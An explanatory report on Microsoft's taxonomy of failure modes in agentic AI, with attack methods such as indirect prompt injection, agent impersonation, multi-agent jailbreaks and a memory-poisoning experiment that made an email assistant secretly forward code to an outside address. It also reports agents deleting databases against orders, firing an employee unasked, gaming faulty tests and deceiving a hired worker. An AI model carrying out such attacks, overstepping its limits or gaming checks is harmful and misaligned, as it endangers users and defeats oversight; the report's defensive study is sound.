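# Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems

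## Where did the taxonomy come from, and how was it made?

Microsoft's AI Red Team published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a whitepaper by Pete Bryan, Giorgio Severi and colleagues, in April 2025. The team attacks Microsoft's own AI products to find their weaknesses before outsiders do. The paper lists 27 ways AI agents can fail, along with countermeasures, and describes one experiment, an attack on the memory of an email assistant. Bryan led the work on the list, and Severi led the experiment.

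In its launch post, Microsoft described how three groups could use the taxonomy. It advised engineers who build agents to use it at the design stage, alongside their existing security reviews. Security and safety staff could use it to plan test attacks before a product went on sale. People who manage risk in large organisations could use it as an overview of what can go wrong, including the older problems that agents inherit from other AI systems.

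### Agents and red teaming

People in the industry still disagree about what counts as an agent. Bryan and colleagues started from the World Economic Forum's definition of agents as "autonomous systems that sense and act upon their environment to achieve goals". Most such systems run on a language model, the kind behind a chatbot, connected to tools such as a mailbox or a database. When someone asks about a meeting, a chatbot can only write an answer, but an agent can look through the calendar, pick a time and send the invitations. If it misread the request, the invitations may go out before anyone notices.

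In a multi-agent system, several agents pass messages or tasks to one another. Bryan and colleagues describe three arrangements: a hierarchy, in which one agent plans the work and hands out tasks; a group of equals that tries to reach agreement; and a network of agents from separate systems, which may be physically apart, like a swarm of drones. In their example, a system investigates security alerts using separate agents for threat intelligence, the affected computers and malware, which together prioritize incidents for human analysts. Messages between agents can cause failures that cannot occur in a lone chatbot.

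Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's AI Red Team began in 2018, when its members mostly looked for ordinary software vulnerabilities and inputs that would fool the machine learning models of the time. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products.

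One attack from those operations, indirect prompt injection, matters throughout the taxonomy. Microsoft calls it cross-domain prompt injection, or XPIA. For example, a scammer might email someone who uses an AI assistant to summarise their messages, and include a hidden line that tells the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and print a malicious link. When the user asks for a summary, the model reads the hidden line too. Language models often fail to distinguish text they should process from instructions they should obey, so the link may appear in the summary, where the user has reason to trust it. If the assistant can only write summaries, the attacker still needs the user to click the link. An agent that can send mail or open files could carry out the hidden instruction itself.

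### Microsoft's earlier lists

The team began cataloguing failures before the current generation of language models. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) brought together researchers from Microsoft, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and Harvard Law School. More than 200 papers on attacks against machine learning had appeared in two years, and practitioners could not keep up, let alone lawyers and policymakers. The researchers wanted one table that all three groups could use. They tested an early version with teams across Microsoft, 23 outside partners, standards organisations and governments, then revised it using their feedback.

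They divided the table by whether somebody caused the failure on purpose. Eleven entries are intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system. In a poisoning attack, for instance, the attacker contaminates the data a model learns from. Researchers had tried this on a model that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin. By adding malicious samples at a rate of 8%, they changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. In model stealing, the attacker sends a commercial model many ordinary queries and builds a copy from the answers. Copying one credit risk model took 1,150 queries and less than ten minutes. Other entries in this group cover tampering with a public model that other people will download, and recovering private training data from a finished model.

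The remaining six are unintentional failures, in which a system produces a formally correct but completely unsafe result. A cleaning robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, which Siva Kumar and colleagues classify as a side effect. They call failures that appear when conditions differ from those of training or testing distributional shift. In one simulation, agents that had learned to reach a goal while avoiding lava stopped avoiding the lava after the experimenters moved it slightly.

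For each intentional failure, the 2019 table also records whether the attacker breaks the rules of access in the traditional sense. In seven of the eleven cases, the attacker does not. For example, someone who steals a model sends it only the kind of query that any customer may send. This was new to many of the intended readers. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that developers and lawyers tended to picture familiar crimes such as data theft. Indirect prompt injection is not on the 2019 list, but it doesn't require breaking those rules either, since anyone may send an email.

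The list soon became part of Microsoft's engineering routine. In November 2019, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh et al., 2019) used it as the basis for a guide to threat modelling, the practice of working out in advance how someone might attack a system. Much of the guide consists of questions for a security review, such as how you would know if an attacker had tampered with your training data, who can contribute to that data, and whether a customer could recover it by querying the model. It then goes through the attacks one by one, and for most of them it gives countermeasures, the nearest equivalent in traditional computer security and a severity rating. For example, it rates targeted data poisoning "Critical" and poisoning that merely degrades a dataset "Important".

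A companion document, the "bug bar" by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), helps the company decide how urgently to respond once someone has reported a vulnerability. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe it as a scale that rates machine learning vulnerabilities alongside ordinary software bugs. It covers only the intentional failures in the 2019 taxonomy. Accidental failures, such as a robot knocking over vases, are left out because they do not fit the process by which security staff respond to incidents and release fixes.

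In October 2020 Microsoft followed with the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which was aimed even more directly at security staff. It released the matrix with MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and 11 other organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The matrix follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of what hackers do, because security analysts already knew it. The 2019 list names kinds of failure, whereas the matrix breaks an attack into tactics, which are its stages, and techniques, which are the means of completing each stage. Microsoft and MITRE filled it with behaviour they had found to work against real production systems. They noticed, for instance, that attackers who steal a model usually use the copy to work out how to evade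 the original.

In spring 2021 MITRE and its partners released a second version, renamed MITRE ATLAS, which they have since extended to generative AI. In one 2023 case that MITRE cites, an attacker used indirect prompt injection, through a malicious website and a ChatGPT plugin, to take over a chat session and extract its history.

By January 2025, three months before the whitepaper, the red team had its own scheme for describing its findings. Bullwinkel and colleagues split every case into five parts: the system under test, the actor, the tactics and techniques, the weakness that makes the failure possible, and the impact. In the email assistant example, the actor is the scammer, the weakness is the model's trouble separating instructions from data, and the impact might be malware on the user's computer. The actor need not be hostile. In one operation the team played a distressed user confiding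 in a chatbot, and in another an average user asking an image generator for "a secretary" and "a boss". The team sorted impacts into security, such as stolen data, and safety, such as harmful or illegal content.

Bryan and colleagues first divide failures by the kind of harm that results, whereas the 2019 taxonomy divided them by whether an attacker was involved. A security failure is a loss of the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, the same three properties used to label attacks in the 2019 taxonomy. A safety failure is a failure of responsible AI practice, typically one that harms users or society. The old division partly survives because most of the security failures involve an attacker, though some can occur without one.

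Bryan and colleagues also ask whether each failure is new to agents. In January, Bullwinkel and colleagues had discussed indirect prompt injection among the new vulnerabilities that AI models bring to software. In April, Bryan and colleagues classed the same attack as "existing" because they were comparing agents with other generative AI systems. "Existing" therefore doesn't mean that a failure is familiar or well understood.

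### How the team built the 2025 list

According to the whitepaper, the team began by trying to establish what agents are and what they will become. It did so in two stages. Its members first held systematic interviews with outside practitioners who were developing agents or the software frameworks for them. They then worked with colleagues across Microsoft, including its research division, its security response centre, its Office of Responsible AI and several groups that were building agents themselves. The systems they heard about ranged from a single agent that follows fixed steps when a user asks, to groups of agents that react to events and choose their own course. To cover this range, they defined their scope by five capabilities, of which most agents have some or all:

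- autonomy, the ability to make decisions and act towards an objective;
- observation of the environment;
- interaction with the environment, which means changing its state;
- memory, about the user, the task or the surroundings, over short or long periods;
- collaboration with other agents.

The team expected failures to occur in these same capabilities. An attacker can use memory, for example, to store an instruction that will take effect later.

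After settling the scope, the team attacked existing agents to make them fail. It also reviewed code and threat models for failures that could happen but had not yet, and consulted Microsoft's security and responsible AI experts. For systems that did not exist yet, it talked to researchers developing new designs and read published work on agents.

The launch post gives a somewhat different account, in which red teaming came first. The team catalogued failures it had found in Microsoft's own agents, then asked colleagues across the company to vet and refine the catalogue, and finally interviewed outside practitioners to polish it. The two accounts may describe overlapping work, but the order matters because a list that began with red teaming would be, at its core, a record of things that happened, while one that began with interviews and internal consultation would contain more informed predictions.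 The whitepaper does not settle the question, because it marks none of the 27 failure modes as observed or anticipated and does not give the number of interviews or of systems tested. Microsoft's later *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) suggests prediction, since it calls the first version "largely forward-looking".

### A failure analysis without scores

Bryan and colleagues call their method a "failure mode and effects analysis", a term with a long history in engineering. The US military developed the technique in the 1940s, and according to ASQ's *FMEA*, a guide from the American Society for Quality, it is now a common tool of risk analysis. Engineers take a product or process apart, function by function. For each function they list the ways in which it could fail, and for each failure they trace the consequences. Then they score it. IEEE's *Failure Mode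 And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* gives the three usual ratings: severity, or how bad the effect would be; occurrence, or how likely the failure is; and detection, or how likely someone is to catch it in time. A high detection score means that the failure is hard to catch. The product of the three is the Risk Priority Number:

Risk Priority Number = severity × occurrence × detection

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and each rating runs from 1 to 10. The agent might pay the same invoice twice, which is a nuisance (severity 4) and fairly common (occurrence 5), but the accounts department spots it quickly (detection 2), so the number is 4 × 5 × 2 = 40. It might also pay a forged invoice, which is rarer (occurrence 3) but more costly (severity 8), and nobody may notice for months (detection 8), so the number is 8 × 3 × 8 = 192. The company should deal with forged invoices first, even though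 double payments happen more often. If it then requires a person to confirm every new payee, the detection rating might fall to 2 and the number to 48. In ASQ's own example, a manufacturer that packs tablets took action on failure modes that scored above 125 until all of them scored below it.

The whitepaper doesn't score failure modes for severity, occurrence or detection, so a reader cannot rank them from the information it provides. For the ten novel failure modes, the authors list likely effects and the kinds of system where each is likely to occur. For the seventeen existing ones, they explain why agents increase the risk. They occasionally compare failure modes, as when they call indirect prompt injection "potentially the most significant failure mode".

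How serious this omission is depends partly on how "failure mode and effects analysis" is defined. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, use the term only for listing failures, causes, effects and countermeasures. When analysts also rank the failures, they call it a "failure mode, effects and criticality analysis". Under these definitions, the whitepaper's label is roughly right. ASQ treats the two terms as synonyms and includes ranking in the method, which would make the whitepaper's analysis incomplete.

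Bryan and colleagues do not discuss the missing scores directly, but they explain why a single ranking would be difficult. The effects of a failure depend on the agent's context and architecture, and some of the 27 failure modes will not apply to a given agent at all. This argument is reasonable, since false content in an agent's memory matters little if the agent only suggests restaurants, but a great deal if it forwards confidential mail. ASQ also warns that the three ratings become unreliable when data are lacking, and in April 2025 few organisations had run agents for long. Safety failures are especially hard to rate because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, what counts as harmful content is partly subjective, whereas the severity of a traditional security flaw is usually straightforward to assess.

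Later work shows that scoring is feasible for a particular system. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapted the technique to an early-stage agentic system that processes audit documents. They replaced detection with exposure, meaning how much of the system a failure affects and for how long, and sorted failures into four levels of severity. Over 220 test runs, their rules sent 243 critical findings to human investigators and left 10,210 lesser ones to automated tracking. They add that the specific calibrations hold only for that domain, which supports Bryan and colleagues' point about context.

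In Microsoft's 2019 threat-modelling guide, Marshall and colleagues also covered systems they had never seen, but they still rated most of the attacks and explained where context would change a rating. The recovery of private training data, for example, is "Important" by default and "Critical" if the data are sensitive or identify a person. Bryan and colleagues could have given at least the security failures in the 2025 list a default rating, with a note on what would raise or lower it. Without default ratings, each team that uses the list has to work out its own priorities.

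## What are the 27 failure modes, and how are they sorted?

Bryan and colleagues sort the failure modes by whether they concern security or safety, and by whether they are novel or existing. A novel failure mode is unique to agents and has not been observed in non-agentic generative AI systems. An existing one also occurs in other AI systems, but agents make it more likely or more damaging.

| Novel, security | Novel, safety | Existing, security | Existing, safety |
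|---|---|---|---|
| Agent compromise | Intra-agent responsible AI issues | Memory poisoning and theft | Insufficient transparency and accountability |
| Agent injection | Harms of allocation in multi-user scenarios | Targeted knowledge base poisoning | Parasocial relationships |
| Agent impersonation | Organizational knowledge loss | Indirect prompt injection (XPIA) | Bias amplification |
| Agent flow manipulation | Prioritization leading to user safety issues | Human-in-the-loop bypass | User impersonation |
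| Agent provisioning poisoning | | Function compromise and malicious functions | Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent |
| Multi-agent jailbreaks | | Incorrect permissions | Hallucinations |
| | | Resource exhaustion | Misinterpretation of instructions |
| | | Insufficient isolation | |
| | | Excessive agency | |
| | | Loss of data provenance | |

### The ten novel failure modes

In all six novel security modes, someone attacks a system, usually one with several agents. In agent compromise, the attacker takes over an existing agent by giving it new instructions or a model that the attacker controls. In the whitepaper's scenario, the attacker uses a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, to change an agent's instructions so that it rejects all future requests. The agent then refuses the next user's legitimate request.

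Agent injection means adding malicious agents to a system. If the system decides by consensus, for example, an attacker could add ten agents that vote together to swing every decision. In agent impersonation, the new agent poses as an existing one. An attacker adds an agent with the same name as the existing "security_agent", and work meant for the real one goes to the impostor. Agent provisioning poisoning targets the process that creates agents. The attacker adds a step that appends text to each new agent's system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model. The added text creates a backdoor that is triggered only when a user's request contains a particular pattern.

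In agent flow manipulation, an attacker changes the order in which agents work or stops them early. Bryan and colleagues give the example of a crafted prompt that makes one agent end its output with the word STOP, which the underlying software treats as a command to finish. The remaining agents, including any that perform security checks, then never run. Multi-agent jailbreaks evade filters that look for known jailbreak text. The attacker works out how the agents are connected and writes a prompt that leads the second-to-last agent to generate the jailbreak text and pass it to the last one.

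These six modes differ more in how the attacker gets in than in what happens afterwards. Bryan and colleagues give agent injection and provisioning poisoning the same impact as agent compromise, and describe agent compromise as the main result of a multi-agent jailbreak. The distinctions still help a defender, because protecting the process that creates agents is a different job from checking the messages agents exchange.

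The four novel safety modes can occur without an attacker. "Intra-agent responsible AI issues", despite the name, concerns messages between agents. For example, a user reads each agent's raw output to learn how the system reached a decision and finds unfiltered harmful language. In the scenario for harms of allocation, an agent manages the calendars of staff around the world. Because it has no instructions on how to weigh their needs, it favours people in the US, and colleagues elsewhere get worse working hours.

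Organizational knowledge loss can occur when a company delegates too much to agents. In the paper's example, a company leaves its financial records to an agent, the agent's supplier goes out of business, and nobody at the company knows how to produce the accounts. The last novel mode, prioritization leading to user safety issues, occurs when an agent puts its objective ahead of the safety of people or other systems. For example, a laboratory agent told to produce a harmful compound does so even though there are people in the room.

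### The existing modes, and why agents make them worse

Bryan and colleagues most often attribute the added risk to greater autonomy. In their example of indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants a document containing an instruction to send all documents to an outside address. Every time the agent retrieves that document, it adds the instruction to its work. An agent that acts on its own can send the documents before anyone reads the planted text.

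Incorrect permissions arise when an agent can see or do more than its users can. For example, an agent reads confidential personnel records and gives selected employees a list of actions to take. One of them then uses a carefully worded prompt to get the raw records as well. Agents need broad access to be useful, so Microsoft expects this failure to become more likely and more harmful, especially when several agents combine their permissions.

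Excessive agency occurs when nobody has set clear enough limits on what an agent may do. For example, a manager asks a personnel agent for advice on helping an underperforming employee. The agent, which has access to every function of the personnel system, decides that dismissal is the best solution and fires the employee without consulting the manager. Microsoft expects autonomy to make this failure more likely, because developers who want an independent agent will tend to give it too much freedom.

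Loss of data provenance means losing the record of where data came from. For example, a system might use classified data that its user is not allowed to see, with a filter to keep that data out of the answer. If the "classified" label is lost when one agent passes the data to another, the filter no longer recognises the data, and the user sees it when the agent justifies its decision. Microsoft attributes the greater risk to agents' wider access to data and their complexity, not to autonomy as such.

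A person's approval offers little protection if they don't know what they are approving. In the scenario for insufficient intelligibility, a system asks to send an email without showing the recipients or the contents. The user agrees, and a sensitive document goes to people who should not have it. Agents can take a wider range of actions than other AI systems, and their reasoning is harder to follow. According to the paper, organizational knowledge loss makes this worse, because staff who have lost the relevant skills may be unable to judge a request even with all the details.

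Most of the other existing security modes involve an attacker:

- Memory poisoning plants malicious content in the agent's own memory.
- Knowledge base poisoning corrupts the documents that an agent consults. An employee might add praise for themselves to the feedback used in performance reviews.
- Function compromise turns one of the agent's tools against it, as when an attacker alters a plugin to send documents to the wrong address.
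- Human-in-the-loop bypass can work by flooding a user with approval requests until they stop reading them.
- Resource exhaustion uses up shared capacity. In the example, one prompt makes a system call its reviewing agent 100,000 times.
- Insufficient isolation lets an agent's actions reach other systems. Code that the agent writes might retrieve data from a database it was never meant to touch.

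The remaining safety modes can occur without an attacker, though some could involve one. A company may be unable to defend its bonus decisions in court because its agent kept no records. A vulnerable user may become romantically attached to an agent and feel a loss when an update resets its personality. In an example of bias amplification, an agent that remembers a user's misogynistic views may start repeating them. In the user impersonation scenario, a new employee mistakes a colleague's agent for the colleague and gives it important information, which nobody acts on.

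Microsoft's taxonomy leaves out failures that agents inherit from their underlying models unless agency adds something to them. It includes hallucinations, which are confident statements of false information, because an agent can act on them. A chatbot that gets a melting point wrong displays a wrong number, but in the whitepaper's scenario, an agent with robotic tools heats a material to the wrong temperature and damages the equipment. Microsoft warns in the whitepaper that the list is not exhaustive, and called it a first iteration at publication.

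### Eight effects

Bryan and colleagues separately define eight effects that these failures can have:

- agent misalignment: the agent pursues a purpose that its user or creator does not want;
- agent action abuse: an attacker uses the agent's abilities for a malicious task, although the agent keeps its original purpose;
- agent denial of service: the agent can no longer do its job, or does it too badly to be usable;
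- incorrect decision-making: a person or the system makes a bad decision because of faulty information or a faulty process;
- user trust erosion: people lose trust in a system, process or organisation;
- impact outside the intended environment: the agent affects something beyond the boundaries that its creator or user intended;
- user harm: the agent's actions or output hurt a user, physically or psychologically, for example;
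- knowledge loss: a person, an organisation or society loses knowledge or abilities.

All six novel security modes have the same six effects, which are all those on the list except knowledge loss and impact outside the intended environment. The effects therefore don't help distinguish these modes or decide which to deal with first. The effects of the novel safety modes vary more. For example, organizational knowledge loss leads to knowledge loss and incorrect decisions, while the calendar agent's favouritism leads to user harm, loss of trust and incorrect decisions.

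The taxonomy lists effects only for novel modes, and none of those lists includes "impact outside the intended environment". It defines this effect but never assigns it to a mode, even though the effect almost exactly describes insufficient isolation, an existing mode.

### Three accidents in three different cells

The boundaries between the grid's categories are easiest to test on accidents that involve no attacker, as in three of the whitepaper's scenarios. In the first, the personnel agent dismisses an employee. In the second, an agent that has to keep adding entries to a database deletes all the old ones because storage is running out. In the third, a user discussing a single record tells an agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table.

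In each case, an agent with broad powers takes a drastic step nobody wanted. But the dismissal is an existing security failure (excessive agency), deleting the old entries is a novel safety failure (prioritization), and deleting the table is an existing safety failure (misinterpretation of instructions).

The definitions do not clearly lead to this result. Both deletions count as safety failures, even though a database that loses its contents has lost integrity and availability, which suggests a security failure. The dismissal counts as a security failure, even though harm to a person suggests a safety failure. Reading the security definition as covering only the agentic system itself does not explain the difference, because the database and the personnel system both lie outside it.

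Whether a failure counts as novel or existing depends on how it is described. Misinterpretation is "existing" because a chatbot can misread a request, although only a system that can act could delete a table as a result. Bryan and colleagues describe organizational knowledge loss as a kind of overreliance, a familiar problem with AI, but class it as novel. Excessive agency is "existing" even though it requires some agency. This may be because the software security organisation OWASP had already listed it as a risk for language model applications, as its *Agentic AI* (2025) notes.

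The names of the modes are more useful than the cells. Excessive agency suggests restricting the agent's access, prioritization suggests firm rules about what it must not sacrifice, and misinterpretation suggests asking the user before deleting anything. If an organisation divided the work by cell, the dismissal would go to its security team and both deletions to its responsible AI team, even though limits on irreversible actions would help in all three cases.

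A real accident is even harder to place. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's live database, despite the founder's order to freeze all changes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes this among 695 documented incidents, which it sorts into 12 failure modes. In Microsoft's taxonomy, excessive agency comes closest, but that mode is defined as involving an agent with too little direction, and the founder had given repeated and explicit instructions. Wang and colleagues, who let one incident belong to several modes, file this one under "insufficient control", meaning that users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain an agent.

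Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, also allow several labels. They describe each threat by the part of the system it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates and the type of system in which researchers have tested it. Microsoft's grid could do something similar with a small change, such as marking the dismissal as both a security and a safety failure.

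### Misalignment and reward hacking

Bryan and colleagues list misalignment, a central concern of AI safety research, as an effect and not as a failure mode. They write that it can result from an attack or, without any ill intent, from problems in the data or the model. This broad use of the word makes some sense for an operator, who has to stop an agent that pursues the wrong purpose whatever the cause. But the whitepaper lists misalignment as an effect only for the six novel security modes, all of which involve an attacker, and not for the agent that deletes old database entries to meet its objective.

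Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) separate these causes in *The Shadow Self*. They say that humans lose control when an agent's action falls outside the set of ethically acceptable ones. They call this misuse if the situation is malicious or someone has compromised the agent. Otherwise, it is a malfunction if the agent is unreliable and misalignment if the agent works properly. In one example of misalignment, an agent summarising hospital records under time pressure uploads patients' data to an outside service to speed up the work, although nobody asked it to. Chen and colleagues tested 21 agents in harmless situations of this kind and found that misalignment was common, although its rate varied between models. Under their definitions, Microsoft's six novel security modes are all misuse, and the agent that misread "get rid of it" malfunctioned.

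OWASP gives "misaligned and deceptive behaviors" a separate entry and notes that they can arise without direct malicious input. In one of its examples, an AI agent pretended to have impaired vision so that a person it hired would solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out.

Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy had two entries for failures of this type, side effects and reward hacking. Side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase, partly survive in the 2025 list as "prioritization leading to user safety issues", but reward hacking is missing. Siva Kumar and colleagues defined it as unintended behaviour that results from a mismatch between the reward a system receives and what its designers want. For example, a coding agent might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. Siva Kumar also co-wrote the 2025 whitepaper, so the team presumably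 knew of the idea, but the paper does not explain why it is missing. Reward hacking does appear in later lists. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misaligned agents, has a category for it, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists it as a threat that emerges without an attacker.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that reward hacking can spread from one agent to another. This counts against excluding it under the taxonomy's rule on inherited failures, though one could argue that it is a failure of the underlying model. In 17 experiments, agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to work around the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent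 as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted each submission. The experiments included 20,111 agents in total, counting each working session as one agent.

Only 7% of the agents that worked alone cheated, but 33% of those in teams did so in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid found that the cause was a single line telling teams that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Once a teammate's accepted cheat was in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

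Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating also carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

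These numbers come from a narrow setting. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and 14 of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model. Behavior also differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The study therefore shows that cheating can spread between agents, but not how often it does in practice.

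None of the 27 failure modes fully covers this behaviour. Agent compromise requires an attacker, and Vaid's agents had none. Misinterpretation of instructions is a poor fit because the rule was explicit, although some agents treated the earlier acceptance as permission. Prioritization nearly describes the act, since the agents put passing the test ahead of the rule, but that failure mode concerns safety, and nobody's safety was at stake. The way the cheating spread most resembles bias amplification, in which one agent passes its bias on to others, but cheating on a test is not a bias in that sense.

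The whitepaper's rule on inherited failures doesn't explain the gap either, because an isolated model cannot copy a teammate. A failure that arises from communication between agents should count as novel under the whitepaper's definition. A team that noticed the cheating could record its effects as misalignment and incorrect decision-making, but nothing in the list would have prompted the team to look for cheating beforehand. The 2026 revision did not fill this gap. It added "goal hijacking", but Microsoft defines that as the result of adversarial instructions.

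## What did the memory poisoning experiment show, and what defences follow?

The whitepaper's only experiment tests memory poisoning, which the taxonomy lists as an existing security failure. Bryan and colleagues built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested whether a single malicious email could make it leak later correspondence.

The assistant had procedural memory for ways of doing things, episodic memory for past events, and semantic memory for facts, such as who runs a project. It used these memories through retrieval, in which software searches for the stored notes closest in meaning to the current task and adds them to the text the model reads before it answers. In a traditional retrieval system, people usually choose what is stored, but this assistant decided for itself when to read from its memory and when to write to it.

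### One poisoned email, then thirty ordinary ones

The assistant could respond to an email, ignore it or notify the user, and it had one example of each action to guide it. The poisoned email arrived first, followed by thirty test emails, ten for each action. The attack targeted the ten that called for a response, all of which were about the company's internal code and APIs, the interfaces programs use to communicate.

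For the attack to work, the assistant had to store a malicious instruction, retrieve it later and obey it. The instruction came in an email that looked like a routine question from a colleague, and it told the assistant to send future messages about code to an outside address. The assistant saved it in its semantic memory, among its facts about the company. To retrieve it, the assistant had to search its memory when a genuine email about code came in. Nothing in the system checked whether the instruction was legitimate, and nobody had to approve the forwarding.

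In the first round, the attack succeeded for four of the ten emails. It failed for the other six because the assistant replied without checking its memory. The team then changed the system prompt, telling the assistant to search its memory before responding to any email and to save new information relevant to the user's work. The attack's success rate rose to more than 80%.

A user would have had little reason to suspect anything, since the assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly. The wording of the poison affected how visible the leak was. When the poison was a simple instruction to forward emails, the assistant often mentioned the forwarding in its reply. With a reworded version, it answered the sender normally and then forwarded the thread separately.

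### How strong the evidence is

These results come from a small number of trials on one assistant and one model. Four successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 17% to 69% (95% Wilson interval). That range assumes the trials were independent, which is doubtful if all ten replies drew on the same stored copy of the instruction.

Bryan and colleagues do not give the number of trials in the second round. If it was ten again, "more than 80%" means at least nine successes, and nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 60% to 98%. That range overlaps with the one for the first round, so the figures alone do not establish how much the new prompt helped the attacker. The explanation is more convincing than the figures, because the team saw why the first attacks failed and then removed that obstacle. However, the new prompt told the assistant to check its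 memory "especially when dealing with our code infrastructure", which was the subject of the attack. A more general reminder might have helped the attacker less.

A developer could easily make the same change for good reasons, since an assistant that forgets to consult its notes is less useful. But the change also made the attack more reliable. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found the same trade-off in a much larger test. They attacked two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running on the same model. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory into every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when it decides to search for them. The attack planted a poisoned memory in Hermes in 67% of cases and in OpenClaw in 34%. Once planted, the memory influenced a later session in 65% of cases for Hermes and 17% for OpenClaw.

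### What later attacks add

Later experiments show that the problem also affects models other than GPT-4o and assistants other than Microsoft's. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent poisoned emails and calendar invitations to office assistants with five memory designs and four models. The assistants stored the poisoned content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time.

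Severi, who led the 2025 experiment, studied memory poisoning again with Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues in *MemoryDojo* (2026). They gave agents long series of tasks, inserted poison once, and tracked it through five memory systems. Poison that wasn't tailored to the memory system changed the agents' later behaviour in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the system. When another model rewrote the poison to suit each system, the range rose to 30% to 71%.

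*MemoryDojo* also complicates the 2025 explanation that the attack failed only when the assistant did not check its memory. When agents retrieved the untuned poison, they did what the attacker wanted in less than a quarter of tasks, though some of those tasks may have given them little occasion to. The attack therefore requires the agent to check its memory, but that is not always enough for it to succeed.

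Microsoft's assistant was also easier to attack because the poisoned email arrived before every other email, so it had few competing memories. When Yang and colleagues filled the agents' memories with about 50 harmless conversations before adding the poison, it affected at most 5% of later tasks in any system. With one system, Memora, it still affected at least one task in 45% of runs, which might be enough for an attacker who needs only one leaked document.

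Newer models resist simple attacks better. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested single-email attacks on personal agents. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave the user no sign of it and later acted on it. Simple handwritten attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the agents were checking mail in the background, emails written by a model trained for the purpose succeeded 87.5% and 71.4% of the time, respectively. An email like the one from 2025 might well fail against these models, but a more capable attacker could still poison their memory.

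Outside the laboratory, the best-documented cases involve advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant promotional memories in AI assistants. Many of the links were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking one opens the user's own AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, which contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Ordinary businesses are therefore already using the technique, but Microsoft did not report how many attempts changed an assistant's memory, so its review gives little indication of how much harm they have done.

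### Seven areas of defence

Bryan and colleagues proposed two remedies for the email assistant but tested neither. One is to require outside authentication or validation for every memory update. The other is to check retrieved memories for relevance and accuracy before they influence an action. Both are forms of memory hardening, one of seven areas of mitigation in the whitepaper. Applied to this assistant, the seven would work roughly as follows:

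| Area | What it could do for the email assistant | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Give the assistant its own account, with fewer permissions than the user and a record of its actions | The assistant could do fewer of the user's tasks |
| Memory hardening | Keep incoming mail from creating standing instructions, and let the user inspect and delete memories | The assistant would learn less by itself or ask the user more often |
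| Control of execution flow | Run a fixed check before every forwarding, whatever the model decides | Unusual but legitimate requests would fail or have to wait |
| Environment isolation | Prevent the assistant from sending mail outside the company | The user would have to write to customers and contractors personally |
| Interface design | Show the user the recipient and contents before anything goes out | More interruptions, and a risk that users approve without reading |
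| Logging and monitoring | Record which memory led to which action, so that staff can trace a leak and remove its cause | Staff time, and another store of sensitive information to protect |
| Prompt-injection controls | Treat the text of an email as information and not as a command | The assistant might ignore genuine requests from colleagues |

Identity and logging would not have stopped the first leak, because the assistant was using permissions it legitimately had, and logs are most useful after a failure. They would mainly limit the damage and help with the clean-up. Defences in the other areas could interrupt the attack, and researchers have since tested several.

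**Prompt-injection controls** work best against poisoned text that looks like a command. Dash and colleagues tested four existing defences against memory poisoning, which caught between 23% and 68% of attacks. The defence with the lowest catch rate also flagged 53% of harmless texts. Torres and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for injections in their own attack emails. It detected 85% of those with blunt orders, but only 6% of those with polite requests or false claims.

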